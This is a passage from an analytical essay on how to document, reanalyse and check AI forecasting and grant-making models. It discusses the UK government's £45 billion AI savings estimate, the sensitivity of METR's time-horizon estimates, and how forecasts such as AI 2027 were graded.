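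The breakdown came out after a member of the House of Lords asked for the method. On 1 April a minister, Baroness Jones, replied in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Electronic Government* (2025) that automating routine tasks accounted for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion and reducing fraud for £6 billion. She promised a detailed methodology "in due course". Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* gave the fraud figure as £10 billion.

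The official note settles the discrepancy by giving £6 billion for fraud and error, as Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, sent the note to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 10 April, and the committee published it two weeks later as *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025). With that figure, the parts add up to £46 billion, which fits "over £45 billion", whereas £10 billion would make the total £50 billion. Since £10 billion is the sum of the two smaller parts, the reporter probably attached a subtotal to the wrong item.

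Clark's note also disclosed that £36 billion was the low end of a range reaching £72 billion. Adding the other two parts gives £46–82 billion. This probably explains why the original review put the benefits at 4–7% of public spending, since if £46 billion is 4%, then 7% is about £80 billion. So the headline figure was a lower bound, and "over" was the right word. By June, however, Clark (2025), in *Digital Technology*, was presenting that lower bound to Parliament as a maximum, with benefits of "up to £45 billion".

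The basis for the £36 billion is harder to find. Computer Weekly reports that officials scaled up an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police to cover the whole public sector. Baroness Jones had mentioned only the Civil Service. In September a third minister described an analysis of 350,000 public sector roles "using Civil Service data" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). These accounts may all describe the same work, but an outsider can't tell which jobs the analysts studied. The public sector employs about 6 million people, and how far the estimate extrapolates from office work to nursing and teaching depends on which jobs were included.

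The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of Government* (2025) records an October 2025 hearing at which the crucial assumption emerged. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the department had assumed that technology could automate 100% of routine tasks. Davies replied that he did not know what a routine task was and wasn't sure the government did either. Fudzilla, a technology news site and a weaker source, quotes the assumption more fully as 100% of routine tasks and 10% of the rest.

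Some of the routine shares are public because POLITICO journalists obtained them through freedom of information requests. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* gives 62% for the most junior grade and 48% for executive officers. Under the rule that Fudzilla quotes, technology would free 53% of an executive officer's time. If it could automate only half of the routine tasks, the figure would drop to 29%. Because this assumption affects the result so much, the original review should have included it.

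Requests for more detail produced little. In late April 2025 a peer asked for the figures by department, the share that would release cash and the investment needed. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology replied two weeks later, in another document titled *Electronic Government* (2025), and began by stating that the review had already published details. The Treasury did not put the £45 billion in its 2025 Spending Review. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, the minister in charge of public spending, called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Jones, 2025, *Public Sector*). Davies noted that the departments' own efficiency plans came to only £8–9 billion. He thought £45 billion might be achievable as better services for the same money, but very hard to achieve as cash.

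The government has since published a better-documented estimate. The Government Digital Service used a language model to score more than 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 Civil Service job descriptions for the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026). This gave an estimate of £6.3 billion a year for the Civil Service, and an earlier analysis gave £23.7 billion for health, education and the police. The framework describes the method and links to code on GitHub that departments can run on their own job descriptions, which is much more than the Senate staff provided. But it doesn't explain how the combined £30 billion relates to the earlier £36 billion.

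The framework also contains an apparent error that any reader can catch. It equates £5.2 billion of the Civil Service gains with 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. That is roughly ten hours a year for each of about half a million civil servants, yet £5.2 billion is about a quarter of the salary bill that the framework's other figures imply. The hours are probably too low by a factor of about 40.

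In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the "supposed £45 billion" in savings under the heading of hype. The committee argued that such projections undermine the government's credibility and demoralise civil servants. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee in 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", and that nobody would ever be able to announce that the savings had arrived. The committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government told it in October 2026 that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for this spending. Without those figures, the net saving will be hard to work out, which makes Gilbert's prediction more likely to come true.

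### Ten years from a few inputs

A model's inputs can all be public and still be wrong. Davidson published the inputs of his Full Takeoff Model, but the forecasters at AI Futures Project, who borrowed many of his modelling choices, say he was far off on some key parameters. They say that fixing the error moves the model's median from about 2040 to about 2030.

Rerunning or rebuilding the model would not have found this, because the program did what Davidson intended. The effect was also much larger than that of the interpolation bug in the AI 2027 model, which moved the median by nine months.

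"Error" may not be the right word, since AI Futures Project has also attributed the earlier date to faster progress than Davidson expected. A value that was wrong when he chose it would be a reason to distrust his other estimates from the same period, while a reasonable value that became outdated would only be a reason to update the spreadsheet more often. To tell which happened, a reader needs the date of each input and the evidence available at the time.

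The correction also needs a record, because an outsider cannot repeat it from the phrase "some key parameters". A short table would be enough if it gave the old value, the new value, the source and the effect on the median for each change. It would also show whether the forecasters had looked for mistakes in both directions. People who already expect AI soon may check the inputs that delay it more closely than those that bring it forward, which can bias the result even if every fix is correct.

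### Whether a record only makes a guess look rigorous

Sceptics of these documentation requirements reasonably worry that readers may trust a guess more because it is recorded with a date, a range and a paragraph of reasons, even though it is still a guess. The same worry applies to expert elicitation, since ten experts who have read the same few blog posts can produce a precise average while sharing the same mistake.

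Presentation can make a figure look more rigorous than it is. The Senate staff reported that AI could replace 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, a figure that depends on a four-point rating by a language model. It looks rigorous because it has seven digits and because of what the staff left out. An entry that reads "GPT-4.1, one prompt, no human check" would make it look weaker. AI Futures Project's label "intuitive guesses" likewise makes its inputs look weaker.

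A record also lets critics correct individual inputs. Kokotajlo read a forecast by an OpenAI employee that put the computing cost of running transformative AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above that of GPT-4. He thought this was far too high, and the two had a productive exchange about that number. If the forecaster had published only a final probability, they could have argued about little except whose intuition was better.

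The £45 billion figure is the best evidence against the objection. It looked most authoritative in January 2025, when nobody outside government knew how officials had calculated it. Each disclosure made it easier to criticise, and the disclosure of the assumption about routine tasks damaged its credibility most.

As the sceptics say, few people will open the table of inputs, so the label has to appear beside the result. In the training example, the funder could write: "$31,700 per research-year; the share who stay is one analyst's guess, and if it is 30% instead of 50%, the grant would probably exceed our ceiling." That sentence is more useful to a board than a long appendix, and it takes a minute to write once the record exists.

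## Whether the conclusion survives other choices and later events

The funder can write that sentence only if a sensitivity analysis has shown that the share who stay matters more than the model's other inputs.

### Which input matters most

The simplest method moves one input across its range and holds the others at their central values.

| Input moved | Cost at the low end | Cost at the high end |
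|---|---|---|
| Share who stay, *s*, from 0.2 to 0.8 | $62,500 | $15,625 |
| Years each one stays, *y*, from 2 to 6 | $50,000 | About $16,700 |

The cost exceeds the $40,000 ceiling if either *s* falls below about 0.31 or *y* falls below 2.5. A board may find these break-even values more useful than the table, because its members can consider whether retention could be that low.

Moving one input at a time misses combinations. With both inputs at their low ends the cost is $125,000, twice the highest figure in the table. A Monte Carlo model does cover the combinations, and the funder can divide the spread of its results among the inputs. The logarithm makes this easy, because it turns the formula into a sum:

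ln(cost) = ln(50,000) − ln(*s*) − ln(*y*).

When inputs are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances. The variance of ln(*s*) is about 0.146 and that of ln(*y*) about 0.095, so *s* accounts for 0.146/0.241, or about 61%, of the variance of the logarithm of cost.

When the cost is measured in dollars, *s* alone explains 58% of the variance and *y* alone explains 36%. The other 6% arises because a short stay raises the cost by more when few people stay. The first two figures are called first-order Sobol indices. If the funder learned the true value of *s*, the variance of the cost would fall by 58% on average, so a survey about retention is a better use of money than an equally expensive one about career length.

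These shares depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If she had been overconfident and put *y* between 3.5 and 4.5, *s* would have accounted for about 97% of the variance of the logarithm, and uncertainty about career length would have seemed unimportant.

Varying the inputs also doesn't test the formula. In the funder's formula, every graduate who stays counts as a gain from the programme, but some would have worked in the field anyway. If that is true of half of them, the central estimate is 40 extra research-years at $50,000 each, and the grant fails the funder's test. Changing *s* or *y* would not reveal this, because the formula has no term for it. Somebody has to add the term or build a second model with a different structure, as Kwa did when he tested the AI Futures Model against one that doesn't use a time horizon.

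### A penalty nobody intended

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, AI Futures Project has called METR's time-horizon tests "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A time horizon is estimated with a statistical model rather than measured directly, and in March 2026 METR published a note on how much the estimate depends on the modelling.

METR has each AI system attempt about 230 tasks several times. It models the probability *p* that the system succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t* as

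*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of three hours, and a slope of 0.6 gives about 70 minutes.

METR meant to choose the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, its program instead maximised

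10 × Σ *w* × [*S* × ln *p* + (1 − *S*) × ln(1 − *p*)] − β²,

where *S* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded and *w* is a weight that limits the influence of large families of similar tasks. The last term is a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system solves most of the tasks, so the data fix the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. The penalty therefore exaggerated the 50% horizons of strong systems, and it tended to understate those of weak ones.

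METR corrected the mistake by raising the value from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR's code and data are public, but rerunning the original code would have reproduced the inflated figures.

### Other choices on the same data

METR then measured how far other defensible choices would move the results.

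| Choice | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to contain | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| A different shape for the success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Mostly 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly down |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% (0–60% is possible) | Up about 20% (0–50% is possible) |
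| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller |
| Dropping the family weights or the shortest tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, and was the most sensitive to these choices because few tasks in the suite were hard enough for it. In one test, METR changed the model's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The formula puts the chance of success on very short tasks near 100%, so a few odd failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter length.

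Task lengths are noisy because they come from human attempts or researchers' guesses. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include several that someone happened to do slowly or guessed too high, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise, but it warns against relying much on the result.

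METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside its very wide confidence intervals, which is fair for one change at a time. But two ordinary choices together were enough to move the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to around the bottom of its 95% interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. When METR both left out the public tasks and corrected for noise, the horizon came out between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve.

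Some of these choices can be tested against data. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for that family from the rest. A version with a single slope for all systems predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, then improved on that version by letting difficulty for AI depend more flexibly on human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a forecast that counts doublings treats these two tenfold increases as equal.

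### The November 2026 measurements

The March percentages apply to an older set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May that was too few, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to carry a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on a wider range of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the older suite, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR also added open-ended tasks, on which the results were less impressive. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff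 considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results bear on the assumption that progress on checkable tasks carries over to research as a whole, which fitting a different curve cannot test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such progress does not carry over. He compared forecasts of the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too long for both.

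The kind of task probably explains part of this gap. METR had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer work than for software. A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the forecasts' slope is too steep, but this is the right kind of data to collect.

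### The trend is sturdier than the level

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

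If every time horizon estimate is 2.3 times too long, a system reaches any target 1.2 doublings later than predicted, which is about five months at one doubling every 4.3 months. A 10% error in the doubling time hardly matters over a year, but over the 16 doublings from 15 minutes to ten years it adds up to about seven months. Choosing a different growth curve changes the forecast much more than either error.

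*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, fits four curves to the older data about equally well. For each curve, the table gives the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which it reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years.

| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
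| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

METR prefers the exponential curve and has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that comparison ends before most of the recent fast growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. This does not settle which curve is right either, because progress could have sped up once and then continued at a new constant rate.

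*METR Time Horizons*, written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of spending on computing power.

In economics, 72% of significant estimates survived reanalysis, but the reanalysts did not have to extend a curve years beyond the data. The choice of curve here is a judgement, so the table of inputs should list it with a name and a date. The modeller should also publish the result for each curve separately, because an average of 2032 and "almost never" would be meaningless.

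Even estimates of current horizons can differ widely when the statistics get more elaborate. The reanalysis estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too high. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thought the most likely explanation was that the two models differed in how they treated tasks whose human completion times were guessed. An outsider would have needed both sets of code to look for the cause.

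### Running a model over the past

A conclusion can survive every reanalysis and still be false. The modeller can test accuracy before the outcome is known by running a backcast, which gives the model only the information available at a past date. A backcast led titotal to the interpolation bug in the AI 2027 model.

In March 2025, for example, METR's long-run trend showed time horizons doubling every six to seven months. Extending that trend by nine months gives growth by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, but according to METR, horizons grew by a factor of about 6. The trend had fit six years of data, yet the extrapolation was too low by more than a factor of two. Forecasters at the time could see hints that progress had sped up since 2024, but they could not tell whether the faster pace would last.

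Backcasts make a model look better than it is when its maker already knows the outcome. Someone who builds a model in late 2026 is unlikely to choose a structure that misses the jump of 2025, so a good fit to that year is weak evidence. The data may also have changed since then. METR's correction of March 2026 altered horizons it had published earlier, and a backcast that uses the corrected values gives the model information nobody had at the time. A fair test needs the old data as well as the old code. Backcasts also can't test an effect that has barely begun, which is why Kwa gave up on a backcast for AI that speeds up its own development.

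### Predictions with dates on them

A prediction made in advance avoids hindsight bias. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

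In November METR added much longer tasks to its suite, which makes her forecast harder to score. When METR last changed the suite and its testing software, in January, each model's estimated horizon shifted somewhat. So whether she was right the first time may depend on which set of tasks is used. A benchmark forecast should specify the version of the benchmark and how the forecast will be scored if the benchmark's owner replaces that version.

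The broadest recent scoring of forecasts is by the writer Benjamin Todd, whose *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

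| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April |
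| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts stayed within his stated range and the other two were far too slow. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

His verdict is convincing for benchmarks and revenue, but the evidence is thinner than the number of questions suggests. The misses are not independent, because one burst of progress in mathematics and programming raises several scores at once. Companies can also train directly on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

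A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest public predictions", five of which had been settled by August. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures include the predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often extreme, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. The questions on both scorecards were chosen after the forecasts were public. A group that wants a credible record should list all its predictions in advance and score every one.

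### The grading of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of that pace. In July it revised this estimate to about 75%.

The result depends on the kind of average used, as the cost of a research-year did. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories, which gives them a worse grade. They published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet, so a reader who distrusts their grading of their own work can redo it.

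Some predictions were badly wrong. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast for OpenAI's revenue was closer, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

METR's 80% time horizon was graded against two curves. It was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph they had publicised. The graph misled at least one critic. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader pointed out that the graph showed four hours by the end of the year and called this strong evidence against the model, when it was evidence against the graph.

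### Whether reproducibility is beside the point

Davidson's model had public formulas, inputs and code, but its date for artificial general intelligence now looks about ten years too late. If people want a forecast to give the right date, a sceptic may reasonably ask what this openness achieved. The usual reply is that people can score a model only if someone has fixed and archived it.

That reply is too strong as a claim about forecasts. Anyone can score Cotra's 24 hours and Todd's 32%, even though neither came with an archived model, because scoring a forecast requires only a number, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome.

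The reply is right about models, because a checker can rerun an archived model with the values that computing power and the other inputs actually took. If the old model then gives the right answer, the error was in the inputs; otherwise it was in the structure. A forecaster who gave only a number that turned out wrong learns only that it was wrong. Davidson's model gives a much earlier date with newer data, which suggests that his inputs were a large part of the problem. The two grades for time horizons also required the old model, since no one could have calculated the 1.04 from the graph. This kind of test doesn't work on a web model that changes every few months, because its owner can always answer that the current version no longer has the flaw.

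A successful rerun is no evidence that a model is accurate, so a funder choosing between two forecasts should give more weight to a good track record than to reproducibility. But few models of AI have a track record yet, and they will never have one unless their versions are archived.

### Outcomes that are distant or depend on the decision

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd could count this forecast as an error less than two years later, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Forecasts that put a development too early are harder to catch. If someone today forecasts a development for 2060 and it never happens, it will be more than 30 years before anyone can show the forecast was wrong.

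A standard can require the modeller to publish what the model implies for the next year or two, with probabilities. The most useful implications are those on which rival models disagree. All the growth curves fit the past data, so another year in which they agree would prove little. They disagree about when the horizon will reach one month. The exponential curve gives only a small chance of this happening before March 2028, while both accelerating curves put the average date earlier than that. To test this, METR or somebody else would have to build tasks long enough to measure a one-month horizon.

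Near-term evidence can also test one step in a longer argument. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, identifies three steps in the argument that AI will rapidly improve itself: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research progress, and that progress produces better AI. Some economists expect the second step to fail because researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson argues that METR's study of Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this view, since extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. He adds that the shortage could still appear later, so he updates only slightly on that step. A modeller who had written down the expected result at each step beforehand would have had less room to interpret the study afterwards.

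Forecasts can also change what they predict. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's graph helped start the campaign to slow AI development. If governments slowed development and powerful AI then did not arrive when predicted, the forecaster could credit the slowdown, while a critic could call the forecast wrong. To prevent this dispute, the modeller should give a forecast for each course of action before the decision and define what would count as taking each one, though only the forecast for the course taken can be scored.

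A funder can sometimes observe what happens both with and without a grant. Suppose 80 equally qualified people apply for the 40 places in the training programme and the funder chooses by lot. Four years later, 20 of those admitted work in the field, and so do 10 of those turned away. The programme added about 10 researchers, not 20, and if each stays four years, an extra research-year costs $50,000. With groups this small, chance alone means the true number added could be anywhere from about 2 to 18, so the funder would need to combine several rounds before relying on the figure. A government that passes a single national AI law has no comparison group and no further rounds to combine.

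## Publication, confidential checking and internal review

When outcomes won't show in time whether a model was right, people can check it only by examining the model itself, and its owner decides who may do that. There is an argument for taking that decision away from the owner.

1. Decisions that affect many people should rest on reasons that others can test.
2. Nobody can test a model without examining it.
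3. Publishing a model does less harm than leaving its errors undetected.
4. So anyone who bases such a decision on a model should have to publish it.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion, because one trusted person can examine a model without everyone else seeing it.

### Reasons that others can test

A model may be only a small part of the reason for a decision. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) learned this by trying to explain its grants. According to its *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*, it published in-depth accounts of most grants until September 2016. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, then announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) that it would no longer do so by default.

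Karnofsky described a growing gap between the funder's reasons for its beliefs and the reasons it could explain in public with reasonable effort. Much of its thinking now came from specialist staff and long conversations with experts. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, which still gave only a broad outline. General readers offered few helpful criticisms, so the funder relied on specialists for those.

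This is a good objection to publishing every reason, but a partial reason can still be wrong, and outsiders can check it. The funder could publish the calculation and say how much it influenced the decision. Lifland did this for AI 2027 by giving an overall forecast later than his models' medians. If a calculation hardly influenced a grant, publishing it as the justification would be misleading, and a short statement of the real reason would be more honest.

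A private foundation can also object that it is spending its own money, though this is less convincing when the money has had tax relief or the grants affect people who never agreed to them. But Karnofsky sensibly distinguished his organisation from GiveWell, which exists to advise the public and so needs to show donors why they should follow its advice. GiveWell still calls transparency a core value. By Karnofsky's reasoning, forecasters who want the public to believe a predicted date, and governments that want support for a policy, owe people more explanation than a donor who doesn't ask anyone to follow their example.

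### Testing without publishing

Outsiders can test models that have not been published. Herndon and GiveWell, for example, found some of the best-known errors in other people's unpublished spreadsheets.

Publication does let critics choose themselves, an advantage that is hard to reproduce in private. Few owners would have picked a graduate student or a pseudonymous physicist to review their work. The British government had a similar experience with its 2050 Calculator, which lets users explore ways of cutting carbon emissions. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) reports that after officials published the model and its assumptions, experts around the world checked it for free. The Chinese government also built its own version.

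The response to the AI 2027 code is better evidence of what a published model attracts than Karnofsky's complaint about unhelpful readers, which seems to contradict it. His two posts on AI argued in prose and gave readers no model to run. However, a famous forecast will always get more scrutiny than an obscure grant calculation.

### The harm that publication can do

A grant model may contain a blunt judgement about one person, such as a 30% chance that a researcher will finish a project. Publishing that figure could humiliate the researcher, and an analyst who expects publication might write 50% instead, which would make the funder's decision worse. In *Information Sharing*, the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder, commits to openness about its grants but wants to protect trust with applicants and keep "zones of confidentiality" for its deliberations. Publishing an average often solves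 the problem. The training programme's funder needs only the share of the 40 graduates who stay, so it doesn't have to publish a prediction about each of them. When there is only one grantee, an average would reveal the individual assessment, so confidential review is the better choice.

AI companies hold some of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research, and they may stop sharing it if forecasters have to publish it. Banning secret inputs would make forecasts easier to check, but it might also make them less accurate, because forecasters would have to ignore evidence such as METR's study of Anthropic. Forecasters who keep one input secret should still publish the others.

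Publishing some models could help people do serious harm. If a model estimates how AI might help someone build a biological weapon, its sensitivity analysis could reveal which step is holding attackers back. Publishing is then riskier than waiting, because it can't be undone once others have copied the file, whereas an owner who waits can still publish later. Very few AI strategy models contain anything this dangerous. A forecast of when coding will be automated, for example, would not help a bioterrorist. Karnofsky raised a milder and more common concern, that details of a grant for policy work can help the grantee's opponents anticipate its next move. That risk usually fades, so the funder could publish once the campaign is over.

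Applicants may also tailor their proposals to a published formula. An applicant who knows the training programme's formula can admit people who were already committed to the field. If 80% of them stay for four years each, a research-year appears to cost only $15,625, although the programme may have added almost nothing. But a critic who saw the formula could point out that it omits what participants would have done anyway, and the funder could add that term. The funder could also publish the formula after each round of applications. Neither remedy works for a model that selects tax returns for audit, because it is useful only while taxpayers can't predict it. Forecasts of AI progress have no applicants, so the objection hardly applies to them.

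Sceptics also worry that readers trust a number too much once they know a model produced it. One research organisation told HM Treasury's reviewers that users of its forecasts sometimes just wanted a single figure. Withholding the model doesn't solve this, because the figure usually circulates anyway, as the Senate staff's figure of 97 million jobs did. The misleading AI 2027 graph is a better example for the sceptics, but critics could compare it with the model only because they had the code.

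### Funders that publish less than before

A compulsory standard could backfire if funders avoid it by not building models. No funder has faced such a rule, so the evidence is indirect. Open Philanthropy used to write a single document as both the internal and public account of a grant. After 2016, it kept writing internal accounts but had other staff prepare the public ones. This saved its grant officers time, but the public accounts no longer helped the funder with its own work.

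Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the word "Open" no longer fitted. In its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires, but this "radical transparency didn't scale well" as it grew. The organisation now treats openness as one of several values.

Coefficient Giving's current policy provides much more disclosure of which grants it makes than of the reasoning behind them. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases include the vast majority of grants, with rare exceptions where publicity could endanger grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. It used to write short summaries for most grants but stopped in mid-2025. In its *Operating Values*, "openness" mainly means frank feedback among staff and a willingness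 to admit mistakes. Under "calibration", staff are supposed to use rough calculations and share their reasoning clearly. Neither value commits the organisation to publishing the calculations, though it does publish some models, including one for valuing economic progress.

EA Funds, which makes grants in the same community, also cut back on publishing its reasoning. Its managers used to explain their decisions in public reports. When it launched a database with basic facts about each grant, it called the old reports excellent but said they had taken too much time.

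These funders explained less, but there is no sign that they stopped analysing. However, they were free to keep their analysis private. If funders had to publish every model, they could avoid publishing only by not using models, so the risk that they would give up modelling is probably higher than these funders' experience suggests. A better rule would apply to the decision instead of the model. For any grant above a certain size, the funder would have to publish its reasons and state whether it had used a calculation and who had checked it, so it could not avoid the requirement by dropping the model.

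Most of the objections concern grants. A forecast of AI progress does not assess applicants, and its makers usually want the public to believe it, so they have little reason to withhold anything except secret inputs. Forecasts are already the easiest models for outsiders to see. For grants, the argument supports requiring an independent check of the model, with publication where it would do little harm.

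### Letting fewer people see the model

Several arrangements allow a check without full publication.

| Arrangement | Who sees the confidential parts | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted data sent to a data editor | The editor's staff or a chosen outsider | The code and a description of the data |
| Certification | The certifier | A verdict on whether the results reproduce |
| Review under a non-disclosure agreement | Reviewers whom the owner accepts | Whatever the agreement allows |
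| Release with ranges | The owner | A working model with less precise inputs |
| Internal quality assurance | Colleagues of the modeller | Often nothing |

The American Economic Association uses the first arrangement for papers with data the authors can't publish. Authors tell the data editor whether the editor or a designated outsider may have a private copy. They must still publish their code, name the source of the data, keep the files for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone trying to replicate the work. The AEA Data Editor notes that authors can sometimes share data from an outside provider this way. The arrangement works well when only the data are confidential. AI strategy has no data editor, so a university or research institute would have to take on the job.

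The French agency cascad certifies research based on data that may not leave a secure system. Pérignon and colleagues explained the method in *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (2019). French authorities let approved researchers analyse confidential records through a secure data centre, the CASD, but not download them. A cascad reviewer obtains permission to work in the same system, receives a copy of the author's working environment, runs the code and compares the output with the article. The reviewer then writes a report, and cascad issues a graded certificate that shows readers whether the numbers reproduce.

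Such a certificate covers only computational reproducibility, so it would not have caught the wrong interpolation in the AI 2027 model. For a closed strategy model, the certifier should also read the formulas, vary the inputs and try a few absurd values. The certificate should identify the model version, list the checks and name any inputs the certifier could not verify.

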